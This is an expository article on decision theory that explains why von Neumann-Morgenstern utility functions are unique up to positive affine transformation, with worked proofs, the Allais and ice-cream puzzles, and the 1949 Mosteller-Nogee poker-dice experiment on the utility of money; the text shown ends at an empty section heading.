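# When two utility functions express the same preferences: uniqueness up to positive affine transformation and changes in attitude to risk

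## Preferences, gambles and the numbers that represent them

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices relate to what it wants and believes. It often represents those wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible result, with higher numbers for results the agent likes better. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent who ranks gambles consistently behaves as though it averaged these numbers, weighting each by the probability of its result, and picked the gamble with the highest average. Some features of the numbers reflect the agent's preferences, while others are conventions, like the zero point of a thermometer. A change in the utility function may therefore express the same preferences in different units, or it may mean that the agent will choose differently.

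### Outcomes, lotteries and rankings

An outcome is one of the final results an agent may end up with, described in all the detail the agent cares about. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a book chapter, points out that hardly anyone simply prefers coffee to beer, because the choice depends on the circumstances. Someone who picks coffee with cereal at seven in the morning and beer after mowing the lawn on a hot afternoon has not changed preferences in between. With money, a full description covers the agent's total fortune and not just the prize, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) observes that people often leave out the rest of the fortune when the decision does not affect it.

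A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each, such as $100 with probability 0.5, $200 with probability 0.2 and $300 with probability 0.3. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1, so sure things and gambles can be ranked together. If the prize in a lottery is a ticket for another lottery, we combine the probabilities. For example, if a coin toss decides between a ticket with a 0.2 chance of some prize and a ticket with a 0.6 chance of it, the agent has a 0.4 chance of the prize. This assumes that the agent cares about the final outcome and takes no pleasure in the extra draw. It is also a strong assumption that the probabilities are known, because few choices outside casinos and similar games come with known odds, according to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk*.

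A preference relation is the agent's complete ranking of a stated set of options, with ties allowed. The basic comparison is "at least as good as". The agent prefers A to B when it finds A at least as good as B but does not find B at least as good as A, and it is indifferent when it finds each at least as good as the other. Many economists equate this ranking with the agent's choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains the choices.

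A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes in a way that represents a preference relation. When the options are all sure outcomes, "represents" means only that one outcome gets at least as high a number as another exactly when the agent finds it at least as good. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates this with Jill, who writes her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row, and then numbers the rows. Any numbering will do as long as higher rows get higher numbers, so 1, 2, 3 is no better or worse than 1, 50, 51. The numbers mark places in a ranking, not quantities of pleasure. It would be a mistake to explain Jill's choice of a banana over an apple by the banana's higher utility, because the higher number only records that she prefers the banana.

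Numbers that record only the order of outcomes are not enough to rank gambles, because ranking gambles requires some way of averaging. Suppose one coin toss leads to outcomes numbered 2 or 4, and another to outcomes numbered 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order and raises the second average to 5, so the second toss now looks better even though nothing about the agent has changed. Ranking gambles by their averages therefore requires numbers that also reflect the sizes of the gaps between outcomes.

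The average in question is the expected utility: the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. For a lottery L with outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

A utility function represents an agent's preferences over lotteries if the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility.

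### One agent and one question

An agent faces three possible outcomes, bad, middling and good, and prefers good to middling and middling to bad. Any scale needs two fixed points, so bad gets utility 0 and good gets utility 1. The ranking then requires only that middling get a utility between 0 and 1.

We can find the utility of middling by finding the chance of good rather than bad at which the agent would be willing to give middling up. Suppose the agent can exchange middling for a lottery that yields good with probability p and bad otherwise. It will presumably swap if p is 0.99 and refuse if p is 0.01, and at some probability in between it will be indifferent. If that probability is 0.5, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Since the agent finds middling exactly as good as the lottery, middling must also have utility 0.5.

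The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory describes a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, so Bangkok sits three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the traveller's utility scale. If the traveller were indifferent at a different chance of Cardiff, Bangkok would get a different number. Someone who would trade Bangkok for a lottery with only a slim chance of Cardiff, and Amsterdam otherwise, evidently thinks Bangkok is only slightly better than Amsterdam.

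All this makes the strong assumption that the agent values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead started from the agent's ranking of lotteries and found conditions on it under which there must be numbers whose expected values represent that ranking.

### Four conditions on the ranking

The modern statement has four axioms. The first, completeness, means that the agent either prefers one of any two lotteries or finds them equally good. This is easier to accept for similar options, such as two investment portfolios, than for very different ones, such as teaching two more people to read and enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. If preference is just choice, completeness holds automatically, because a chooser has to end up with something, but if preference is a judgement, an agent may not have formed one. Most decision theorists therefore require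 only that rational agents could fill the gaps in their rankings without violating the other axioms.

Transitivity means that if an agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it finds A at least as good as C. Somebody who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries should therefore prefer cherries to strawberries. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump" argument. If she preferred strawberries to cherries instead, she would swap strawberries for blueberries, swap the blueberries for cherries, and then pay a little to swap the cherries for strawberries, leaving her with the same fruit and less money.

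Continuity requires that, when one option ranks between two others, there is some probability at which a lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. People accept tiny chances of death for small gains, even though this requirement can look absurd when the worst option is dreadful. Many people who would insist that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, at a tiny risk of being killed by a car.

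Independence means that if the agent finds A at least as good as B, it also finds a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise at least as good as one that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise. Suppose a man plans to have soup rather than salad if the café is open, and to eat at home if it is shut. How good dinner at home would be has no bearing on his choice between soup and salad. According to the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, von Neumann and Morgenstern's own axioms did not include independence explicitly, and the current list of four axioms derives from N. E. Jensen's work of 1967.

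Independence has also drawn some of the best-known counterexamples. Lecture notes from Ohio State University include one by the economist Mark Machina, in which someone would rather watch a beautiful film about Venice than stay at home. By independence, she should also prefer a 99 per cent chance of a trip to Venice and a 1 per cent chance of watching the film to a 99 per cent chance of the trip and a 1 per cent chance of staying at home. But if she has just missed out on the trip, she may not want to watch the film.

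A defender of independence can reply that watching the film after losing the trip is a different outcome from watching the film, and that a full description of outcomes removes the conflict. The reply is reasonable here, but if outcomes can be redescribed freely, any choices can be made consistent. If a man prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, his preferences no longer form a cycle once "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as two outcomes. Nor would preferences ever change, since any new choice could be attributed to a new outcome. The philosopher John Broome proposes treating outcomes as different only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This requires a view about what it is rational to care about, which the four conditions do not supply.

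Some violations involve only sums of money. In a problem that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais in 1953, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. When the 66 per cent chance of $2,400 is replaced with nothing in both options, many of them prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. No assignment of utilities to the three sums fits both choices.

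The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and an agent's ranking of all the lotteries over them. The ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if some utility function represents it, meaning that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The agent need not calculate anything or have heard of utility, because the utilities are derived from its preferences over lotteries. The second half of the theorem is that the utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

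### The same preferences, over which options?

An increasing transformation replaces numbers with others while keeping their order. A positive affine transformation is an increasing transformation that replaces u with au + b, where a is greater than 0 and b is any number. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example, with a = 9/5 and b = 32. Two utility functions are ordinally the same when they rank the sure outcomes the same way, and cardinally the same when they are positive affine transformations of each other.

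Taking square roots, an example that MIT OpenCourseWare uses, preserves the order of utilities but is not an affine transformation. It changes the three-outcome agent's utilities from 0, 0.5 and 1 to 0, about 0.71 and 1. The agent still prefers good to middling and middling to bad, so its choices among sure outcomes stay the same. Its choices can change when it is offered a gamble in place of middling, such as a 60 per cent chance of good and a 40 per cent chance of bad. It accepts this gamble under the original utilities, because the expected utility of 0.6 is more than 0.5. Under the new utilities, it refuses any such gamble in which the chance of good is below about 71 per cent.

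Whether the two functions express the same preferences therefore depends on the set of options, so a claim that an agent's preferences are unchanged is incomplete unless it specifies that set. The functions express the same preferences over the three sure outcomes but not over all lotteries. They also agree when every option is a gamble between good and bad, because both favour the gamble with the higher chance of good. An observer who offered the agent middling against a 30 per cent chance of good, and then against a 90 per cent chance, would see the same two choices under either function. In such offers, the choices differ only when the chance of good is between 50 and 71 per cent.

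The remaining question is which changes to the numbers mean nothing because they leave the agent's ranking of every option in the named set unchanged.

A change like the square root raises a different question, about values. Suppose the three outcomes are no cup of coffee, one cup and two cups. An agent's risk attitude is how it ranks a gamble against a sure amount equal to the gamble's average, and one cup is the average of a coin toss between none and two. With utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, the agent is indifferent between the toss and the sure cup. Taking square roots raises the middle utility to about 0.71, and the agent then prefers the sure cup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on rivals to expected utility describes two people who would share that preference for different reasons. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys each of the first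 several cups equally, but will not give up a guaranteed minimum unless the possible gain is very large. Expected utility theory can account for both only with a function on which the second cup adds less utility than the first, which seems to be true only of the first person.

How much this matters depends on what utility is. Some theorists regard the utility function as a convenient record of preferences, so if two people choose alike, there is nothing more to record. Others think it measures something real, such as strength of desire, so for them the theory has misdescribed the second coffee drinker. They also disagree about whether an agent's values have changed if it ranks all the sure outcomes as before and has only become warier of gambles.

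## Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant

Suppose we multiply the three-outcome agent's utilities by ten and add 3, so that bad, middling and good go from 0, 0.5 and 1 to 3, 8 and 13. We then offer the agent a choice between middling and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of good and a 60 per cent chance of bad. Under the old numbers, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.4, which is less than middling's 0.5. Under the new numbers, it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 3 = 7, which is less than middling's 8. The difference has grown from 0.1 to 1, but the agent still chooses middling.

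It would make the same choice whatever gambles we offered. Let v = au + b, with a greater than 0, and take any lottery over outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on. Its expected utility under v is

p₁(au(x₁) + b) + p₂(au(x₂) + b) + … = a(p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …) + b(p₁ + p₂ + …).

The probabilities add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a times the old expected utility, plus b. Multiplying two numbers by the same positive number and adding the same constant to both cannot change which is larger, so a lottery that had a higher expected utility than another before the change still does. This is the easy half of the uniqueness theorem, which says that every positive affine transformation of a utility function represents the same preferences over lotteries.

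A negative multiplier reverses every preference, including those between gambles, and leaves only ties unchanged, because multiplying both sides of an inequality by a negative number reverses the inequality. If a is −1 and b is 0, the utilities of good, middling and bad become −1, −0.5 and 0. The agent now prefers bad to middling and middling to good, and it accepts the 40 per cent gamble because −0.4 is more than −0.5. Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015), in *Geometry on the Utility Space*, a paper motivated by voting theory, describe this as reversing an agent's preferences without changing their relative intensities. This assumes that the agent still maximises utility. If it minimised the negated utilities instead, it would choose exactly as it did at the start. A multiplier of 0 gives every outcome the same utility, so the agent no longer cares what happens.

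### Why no other change will do

The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if u and v both represent an agent's preferences over lotteries, then v must equal au + b for some positive a and some b. Denti (2015) gives a short proof in *Expected Utility*, a handout for an MIT course in microeconomic theory. The proof locates each outcome between two fixed ones by means of an indifference that both functions must reflect.

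Take two outcomes that the agent does not find equally good, and call the better one g and the worse one w. Now take any outcome x that ranks between them. Its utility u(x) lies some fraction q of the way from u(w) to u(g), so

u(x) = qu(g) + (1 − q)u(w), where q = (u(x) − u(w)) / (u(g) − u(w)).

But qu(g) + (1 − q)u(w) is also the expected utility of a lottery that yields g with probability q and w otherwise. Since u represents the agent's preferences, the agent must be indifferent between x and this lottery. That indifference belongs to the agent, whichever numbers we use to describe it. Since v represents the same preferences, v must also give x and the lottery the same expected utility:

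v(x) = qv(g) + (1 − q)v(w) = v(w) + q(v(g) − v(w)).

Putting in the value of q gives

v(x) = v(w) + a(u(x) − u(w)), where a = (v(g) − v(w)) / (u(g) − u(w)).

If we let b = v(w) − au(w), this becomes v(x) = au(x) + b. The multiplier a is positive because the agent prefers g to w, which makes both u(g) − u(w) and v(g) − v(w) positive. Since neither a nor b depends on x, the equation holds with the same a and b for every outcome between w and g.

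In the example, w is bad and g is good, so a = (13 − 3)/(1 − 0) = 10 and b = 3 − 10 × 0 = 3. Middling is halfway between bad and good under u, so its value under v must be 8, halfway between 3 and 13. With bad fixed at 3 and good at 13, any other value for middling would represent different preferences.

Denti leaves outcomes outside the fixed pair to the reader. The method is the same, except that one of the fixed outcomes is now in the middle. Suppose the agent prefers some outcome y to g. By continuity, there is a probability q at which the agent is indifferent between g and a lottery that yields y with probability q and w otherwise. Both functions have to respect this, which gives

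u(y) − u(w) = (u(g) − u(w))/q and v(y) − v(w) = (v(g) − v(w))/q.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives the same a as before, so v(y) = au(y) + b. The formula is simplest when w has utility 0 and g has utility 1, because y then has utility 1/q. Denti uses this step in an earlier handout for the course. For example, if the agent finds g as good as a gamble that gives y with probability 1/4 and w otherwise, then y has utility 4.

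For an outcome z that is worse than w, it is w that lies in the middle. The agent is indifferent between w and some lottery that yields g with probability q and z otherwise, so

u(w) − u(z) = (q/(1 − q)) × (u(g) − u(w)),

and the same equation holds for v. Dividing one by the other gives a once more. If w has utility 0 and g has utility 1, an agent that needs a 90 per cent chance of g to make up for a 10 per cent chance of z gives z a utility of −9. With a finite list of outcomes, we could avoid both of these cases by choosing the best and worst outcomes as the fixed pair. They are needed when there is no best or worst outcome, as with sums of money that have no upper limit.

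The proof also assumes that the agent prefers some outcome to another. If the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, u and v are both constant, so any positive a works with a suitable b. For example, we can take a = 1 and let b be the difference between u and v. For every other agent, the utilities of the two fixed outcomes determine a and b.

A computer has checked the theorem for finite sets of outcomes. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote the proof in Lean 4, a language whose software verifies each step. The proof uses the best and worst outcomes as the fixed pair and handles total indifference separately. Earlier, in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018) gave computer-checked proofs that a utility function exists and that multiplying it by a positive number preserves the preferences it represents. They did not prove the harder converse,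 that any two utility functions for the same preferences are related by a positive affine transformation.

The theorem covers only utility functions whose expected values rank the lotteries, so another formula, applied to different numbers, might produce the same ranking.

### What survives the change

Since b is the same for every outcome, it cancels when we subtract one utility from another: v(x) − v(y) = a(u(x) − u(y)). If we divide one such difference by another, a cancels too. The ratios of utility differences are therefore the same in every utility function that represents the agent's preferences over lotteries. In the example, the utility difference between bad and middling is half the difference between bad and good under both functions (0.5/1 and 5/10).

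That ratio is the chance of good at which the agent would give middling up, and comparisons between other steps also describe choices. Suppose an agent prefers a coin toss between A and D to a coin toss between B and C. Then

½u(A) + ½u(D) > ½u(B) + ½u(C), which is the same as u(A) − u(B) > u(C) − u(D).

Saying that the step from B to A is larger than the step from D to C therefore means that the agent would choose the first toss, and it need not mean anything more.

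The utilities themselves have no such meaning, so it makes no sense to call one outcome "twice as good" as another. Good has twice the utility of middling when the numbers are 0, 0.5 and 1, but only 1.625 times the utility when they are 3, 8 and 13. If we subtract 0.5 from the original numbers, middling has utility 0 and the ratio is undefined. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. Arbital's online explainer *Utility function* argues that there is also no fact about how much utility an agent has collected over its life, because we could just as easily say that it collected twice as much.

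We can make sense of "twice as good" if we measure both outcomes from a third. The difference in utility between bad and good is twice the difference between bad and middling, whichever of the agent's utility functions we use.

With n outcomes there are n utilities, but we can choose two of them freely as long as the better outcome gets the higher number. The information is in the other n − 2, which the agent's preferences then determine. With only two outcomes, no utilities remain to be determined. The agent prefers one outcome or is indifferent, and saying that it prefers one "by a lot" adds nothing about its choices among gambles between the two. With three outcomes, one utility remains, which is 0.5 for our agent.

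Durand and colleagues represent this count geometrically. If we treat three utilities as the coordinates of a point, all the functions that represent the same preferences form a half-plane, because we can vary a and b separately. To get one point for each set of preferences, we can scale every function so that its lowest utility is −1 and its highest is 1. The resulting points form a closed loop along six edges of a cube. Each edge corresponds to one order of the three outcomes, and the position along the edge gives the utility of the middle one. Our agent, with utilities of −1, 0 and 1, is at the midpoint of its edge. At each corner, two outcomes have the same utility. Under another scaling, the loop becomes a circle, and multiplying an agent's utilities by a negative number moves the agent to the opposite point. Total indifference is a separate point that is not on the circle.

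### Testing two functions for sameness

To find out whether two utility functions express the same preferences over lotteries, we can put both on the same scale and compare them:

1. Choose two outcomes to which the first function gives different utilities, and check that the second function ranks them in the same order.
2. Rescale each function so that the worse of the two has utility 0 and the better has utility 1. To do this, subtract the worse outcome's utility from every utility, then divide by the difference between the two.
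3. Compare the utilities of all the other outcomes. The functions are cardinally the same if and only if every one of these matches.

If the first function gives every outcome the same utility, there is no pair to choose, and the second function passes only if it is also constant.

Li's paper gives the example of someone choosing between holidays, with a utility of 1 for Paris, 0.7 for Rome and 0 for a remote village. A second function assigns them 3, 2.1 and 0. Rescaling it so that the village is 0 and Paris is 1 gives Rome 2.1/3 = 0.7, so the two functions express the same preferences. Li also presents 5, 3.5 and 1 as equivalent, with a multiplier of 4 and a constant of 1, but the same rescaling gives Rome (3.5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.625. The figure for Rome should have been 4 × 0.7 + 1 = 3.8. This error in the example does not affect the computer-checked proof.

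An error of 0.3 is enough to change what the traveller would choose. Offered a 65 per cent chance of Paris and a 35 per cent chance of the village, the original traveller would rather go to Rome, since 0.65 is less than 0.7. The traveller with utilities of 5, 3.5 and 1 would take the gamble, because its expected utility of 0.65 × 5 + 0.35 × 1 = 3.6 is more than 3.5. The two travellers disagree whenever the chance of Paris is between 62.5 and 70 per cent.

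The test can give the wrong answer if we don't check the order of the two chosen outcomes. For example, negating the original utilities gives 0 for bad, −0.5 for middling and −1 for good. If we rescale these to set bad to 0 and good to 1, we divide by −1 and get 0.5 for middling, as with the original utilities. We would then wrongly conclude that an agent with every preference reversed has the same preferences as the original agent.

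We also need to compare every remaining outcome. Suppose we add a fourth outcome, excellent. One function gives the four outcomes 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the other gives them 3, 8, 13 and 20. On the common scale, excellent gets 2 under the first function and (20 − 3)/10 = 1.7 under the second. The functions agree about every gamble among bad, middling and good. But if we offer to exchange good for a gamble between excellent and bad, the first agent accepts when the chance of excellent is above 50 per cent, while the second accepts only when it is above about 59 per cent.

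### The ice cream that nobody got

*Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* (Liron, 2016), a post on the forum LessWrong, presents an apparent counterexample to the theorem. Someone has a utility of 3 for vanilla ice cream and 8 for chocolate. They prefer a 50 per cent chance of chocolate to vanilla for certain, because half of 8 is 4, which is more than 3. Adding 4 to each utility should not change this preference. But vanilla now has a utility of 7 and chocolate 12, and half of 12 is only 6, so the person seems to prefer vanilla.

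The replies to the *Quick puzzle* point out a third outcome. Half the time, the person who gambles on chocolate gets neither flavour. Both calculations use a utility of 0 for this outcome without stating it, even though the second adds 4 to the other two utilities. Adding 4 to this one as well gives the gamble an expected utility of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8. This is 1 more than the utility of vanilla, which is now 7, so the margin is the same as before.

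The puzzle's arithmetic was correct for the numbers it used. Someone with utilities of 0, 7 and 12 does prefer the sure vanilla, but has different preferences from someone with utilities of 0, 3 and 8. If we set "neither" to 0 and chocolate to 1, vanilla's utility rises from 3/8 (0.375) to 7/12 (about 0.58). Adding 4 to the two flavours but not to "neither" makes any ice cream more valuable compared with none, so the new utilities describe someone less willing to risk going without.

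The size of the constant matters when we don't add it to every outcome. If we add b to the flavours and leave "neither" at 0, vanilla's place on the scale is (3 + b)/(8 + b), which passes one half when b is 2. A smaller constant would leave Liron's choice the same and so seem to have changed nothing, even though it would change other choices. As b grows, the fraction approaches 1, and the person will give up vanilla only for a near certainty of chocolate.

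One reply instead assumes that anyone who misses out on chocolate gets vanilla. The gamble then has an expected utility of 5.5, against 3 for vanilla, before the constant is added, and 9.5 against 7 afterwards, so there is again no reversal. The puzzle arises only because "a 50 per cent chance of chocolate" does not specify what happens the rest of the time. Adding a constant can also change the ranking of options when an agent collects rewards step by step, because adding it at every step adds more to longer runs.

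### Why one preference cannot simply be erased

The theorem shows that two expected-utility agents with the same preferences have utility functions that differ at most in their zero and unit. Denti defines a follower of an agent as one that finds A at least as good as B whenever the first agent does. A follower never reverses a preference, but it can be indifferent where the first agent has a preference. Denti proves that an expected-utility agent that follows another either has exactly the same preferences or is indifferent between everything, so it cannot turn only some of the other agent's preferences into ties.

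We can see why by trying to make the three-outcome agent indifferent between bad and middling while leaving its other preferences alone. Bad and middling must now have the same utility, so the obvious choice is to give bad 0, middling 0 and good 1. But the original agent preferred middling to a 40 per cent chance of good, with bad otherwise. The new agent prefers the gamble, which has an expected utility of 0.4, to middling, which has a utility of 0. Removing one preference has therefore reversed the agent's preference between middling and every such gamble in which the chance of good is more than 0 and less than 50 per cent. Apart from changes of zero and unit, the only alternatives are to put good below both bad and middling, which is clearly worse, or to make all three outcomes equal.

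For the general proof, suppose the follower's preferences differ from the first agent's. The follower agrees with every "at least as good as" judgement of the first agent, so the two can differ only where the follower makes an extra one. So there are lotteries A and B such that the first agent prefers A to B, but the follower finds B at least as good as A. The follower also finds A at least as good as B, because the first agent does, so it is indifferent between them. Let f be the follower's expected utility, so that f(A) = f(B). We now need to show that f(C) = f(A) for any other lottery C.

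- If C ranks between A and B for the first agent, then the follower finds A at least as good as C and C at least as good as B. Since f(A) = f(B), f(C) must be equal to both.
- If the first agent prefers C to A, then A is in the middle, and the first agent is indifferent between A and a lottery that yields C with some probability q and B otherwise. An indifference is two "at least as good as" judgements, so the follower shares it. Hence f(A) = qf(C) + (1 − q)f(B). Since f(A) = f(B) and q is more than 0, f(C) = f(B).
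- If the first agent prefers B to C, then B is in the middle, and the first agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with some probability q and C otherwise. The follower shares this indifference too, so f(B) = qf(A) + (1 − q)f(C). Since q is less than 1, f(C) = f(B) again.

Every lottery therefore has the same expected utility for the follower, so it is indifferent between all of them. A single tie in place of a preference is enough to cause this.

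Durand and colleagues prove a more general theorem from which the same result follows directly. They consider a population of expected-utility agents and show that a utility function weakly agrees with every preference the population shares exactly when it is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with weights that are zero or positive, plus a constant. For a population of one agent with utility function u, these are the functions au + b in which a is at least 0. If a is positive, the function represents the same preferences as u, and if a is 0, it represents indifference between all options.

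An agent can agree with two people whenever they agree with each other and still have different preferences from both. Suppose both people give bad a utility of 0 and good a utility of 1, but one gives middling 0.5 and the other gives it 0.8. A third agent that gives middling 0.65 meets this condition. Both people prefer middling to a gamble between good and bad if the chance of good is below 50 per cent, and both prefer the gamble if the chance is above 80 per cent. Between those figures they disagree, so the third agent can prefer either option. An agent that follows only one other agent doesn't have this freedom, because the agent it follows has ranked everything.

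Denti's result also need not hold for an agent that does not maximise expected utility. Imagine one that works out the three-outcome agent's expected utilities and rounds each down to the nearest tenth before comparing them. It never reverses any of the three-outcome agent's preferences, and it still prefers good to bad, but it treats a 51 per cent chance of good and a 59 per cent chance of good as equal. This agent violates independence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it gets one of these gambles or a gamble with a 5 per cent chance of good. Its overall chance of good is 28 per cent if the first gamble is used and 32 per cent if the second is. It rounds these to 0.2 and 0.3, and so prefers the coin toss with the second gamble, even though it is indifferent between the two gambles themselves.

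## Two experiments on the utility of money, and ordinal against cardinal utility

Squaring the three-outcome agent's utilities turns 0, 0.5 and 1 into 0, 0.25 and 1. Like taking square roots, this changes some of the agent's choices among gambles but none of its choices among sure outcomes. The agent used to refuse to exchange middling for a 40 per cent chance of good, with bad otherwise. It now accepts, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.4 and middling's utility has fallen to 0.25. The old and new functions are ordinally the same but cardinally different, and they lead to opposite choices for every such gamble in which the chance of good is between 25 and 50 per cent.

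Many economists of the 1930s would have said that squaring the utility numbers changed nothing, because they thought only their order was meaningful. They were thinking of shoppers, who, at least in theory, know exactly what they are getting.

### Why order is enough for a shopper

Nineteenth-century economists explained demand by the extra satisfaction a buyer gets from each further unit of a good. According to the historian of economics Ivan Moscati, whose book Herfeld reviews in *What We Learn and Do Not Learn from Ivan Moscati's Historical Account*, William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and others thought utility had a unit and could be measured, at least in principle. Vilfredo Pareto and his followers then found that demand theory did not need utility to be measurable in this way. *Choice-Based Cardinal Utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) traces the change from Pareto's *Manual* of 1909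 to John Hicks's work in the 1930s.

Suppose a shopper has $12 to spend on apples at $1 each and loaves at $2 each, and that the utility of a basket is the number of apples multiplied by the number of loaves. The best basket the shopper can afford is six apples and three loaves, with a utility of 18. Four apples and four loaves would give 16, and so would eight apples and two loaves. If we square the utilities, the best basket gets 324 and the other two get 256, so the shopper buys the same things. This would be true at any other prices, so nobody could tell the two functions apart by watching what the shopper buys.

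The extra satisfaction that older accounts attributed to each further unit of a good depends on which utility function we use. With three loaves in the basket, each further apple adds 3 to the original utility. Under the squared function, the first apple adds 9, the second 27 and the third 45, while under the square root each apple adds less than the one before. All three functions describe the same shopper, so we cannot tell from the shopper's purchases whether apples bring diminishing satisfaction. We can tell the rate at which the shopper would trade a little of one good for the other, which at the best basket is half a loaf per apple under all three functions.

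Baccelli and Mongin break this position, ordinalism, into the claims that utility functions only represent preferences, that preferences only rank options, and that choices only reveal that ranking. The second claim is easy to overlook, but if preferences contained more than a ranking, a utility function that only represented them could also contain more. The economist R. G. D. Allen objected in 1935 that no act of choice could express anything beyond a ranking, such as how much more someone wants one thing than another.

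This seems right for baskets of groceries, but it is less convincing once gambles are among the options.

### Poker dice at Harvard

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gave economists a way to measure a person's utility for money from their choices between bets, and to test those measurements against further choices. Moscati (2016), in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, illustrates a test that the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1948. Suppose someone finds $600 exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of $1,000 with $500 otherwise, and $1,000 exactly as good as a 20 per cent chance of $10,000 with $500 otherwise. If we give $500 a utility of 0 and $1,000 a utility of 1, then $600 must have a utility of 0.6 and $10,000 a utility of 5. A 12 per cent chance of $10,000 with $500 otherwise therefore has an expected utility of 0.12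 × 5 = 0.6, so the person must find it exactly as good as $600 if they are maximising expected utility.

Frederick Mosteller, a statistician at Harvard and a friend of both men, tried this on real people with Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology. They ran the experiment from February to May 1949 and published it in 1951 as *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*. Their subjects were ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard.

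Each bet used a version of poker dice. A card showed five numbers, such as 66431, and a sum of money that the subject could win by beating that hand with a roll of five dice. A roll of 22263 would beat 66431, because three of a kind beats a pair. A subject who failed to beat the hand lost 5 cents, and one who refused the bet neither won nor lost anything. The prizes ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07, and the experimenters told everyone the odds. Subjects received a dollar to play with at the start of each session. According to The Harvard Crimson in April 1950, this was their pay for the hour, and they could keep what they won.

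Mosteller and Nogee chose two utilities freely: 0 for neither winning nor losing, and −1 for losing 5 cents. If a subject is indifferent between refusing and a bet that pays M with probability p, then

0 = p × u(M) + (1 − p) × (−1), so u(M) = (1 − p)/p.

If the chance of winning is one in six, the prize that makes the subject indifferent must have a utility of 5, whatever the sum. The odds of each hand therefore determined a utility, and the subject's choices showed which sum of money had that utility. Seven hands, with chances of winning from about 67 per cent down to just under 1 per cent, gave the sums with utilities of roughly 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 101. Mosteller and Nogee joined the points with straight lines. Somebody who cared only about average winnings would be indifferent to the one-in-six bet when the prize was 25 cents, and their graph would be a single straight line.

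They varied the prize money rather than the odds because they thought people understood cents better than probabilities. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either method.

Indifference was harder to observe, since a subject could only accept or refuse a bet. Mosteller and Nogee borrowed an idea from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone. People's judgements of which of two lights is brighter, for example, vary from one occasion to the next, so Thurstone went by how often they gave each answer. Mosteller and Nogee likewise repeated the bets and counted a subject as indifferent when he accepted a bet half the time. This departs from the theorem, in which a preference is fixed and does not come in degrees.

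The experimenters obtained utility curves for all but one of the subjects, an undergraduate whose choices were too erratic. The students' curves tended to be concave, meaning that each further cent adds less utility, which goes with caution about bets. The guardsmen's curves tended to be convex, which goes with a taste for betting. The *Crimson* reported that the students insisted on fair odds, while the guardsmen would bet without them.

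To test the curves, Mosteller and Nogee offered more complicated bets, with two hands shown on a card. The subject won one prize for beating only the weaker hand, another for beating both, and lost 5 cents for beating neither. They used each subject's curve from the simple bets to predict whether he would accept. They judged the predictions "not so good as might be hoped", although the general direction was right. They concluded that it was not unreasonable to think that people maximise expected utility.

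That conclusion is rather generous to the theory. The formula (1 − p)/p gives a number to any prize that makes a subject indifferent, even if no utility function fits his other choices. Suppose four outcomes are assigned utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The gaps between these numbers are meaningful only if the subject also finds a coin toss between the lowest and highest outcomes exactly as good as a toss between the middle two. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, complained that Mosteller and Nogee had not designed their experiment to test such consequences clearly or specified their predictions precisely.

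Subjects may also have treated the stated odds as higher or lower than they were. Suppose a subject is told that he has a 25 per cent chance of winning but acts as though it were 20 per cent. When he is indifferent, the formula gives the prize a utility of 0.75/0.25 = 3, but the probabilities he is using would give it 0.8/0.2 = 4. A bend in his curve may then come from how he treats probabilities rather than how he values money. Mosteller and Nogee pointed out that people distorting the odds could explain why none of their subjects always took the option with the higher average winnings, even if utility rose in a straight line with money.

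### Nonsense syllables at Stanford

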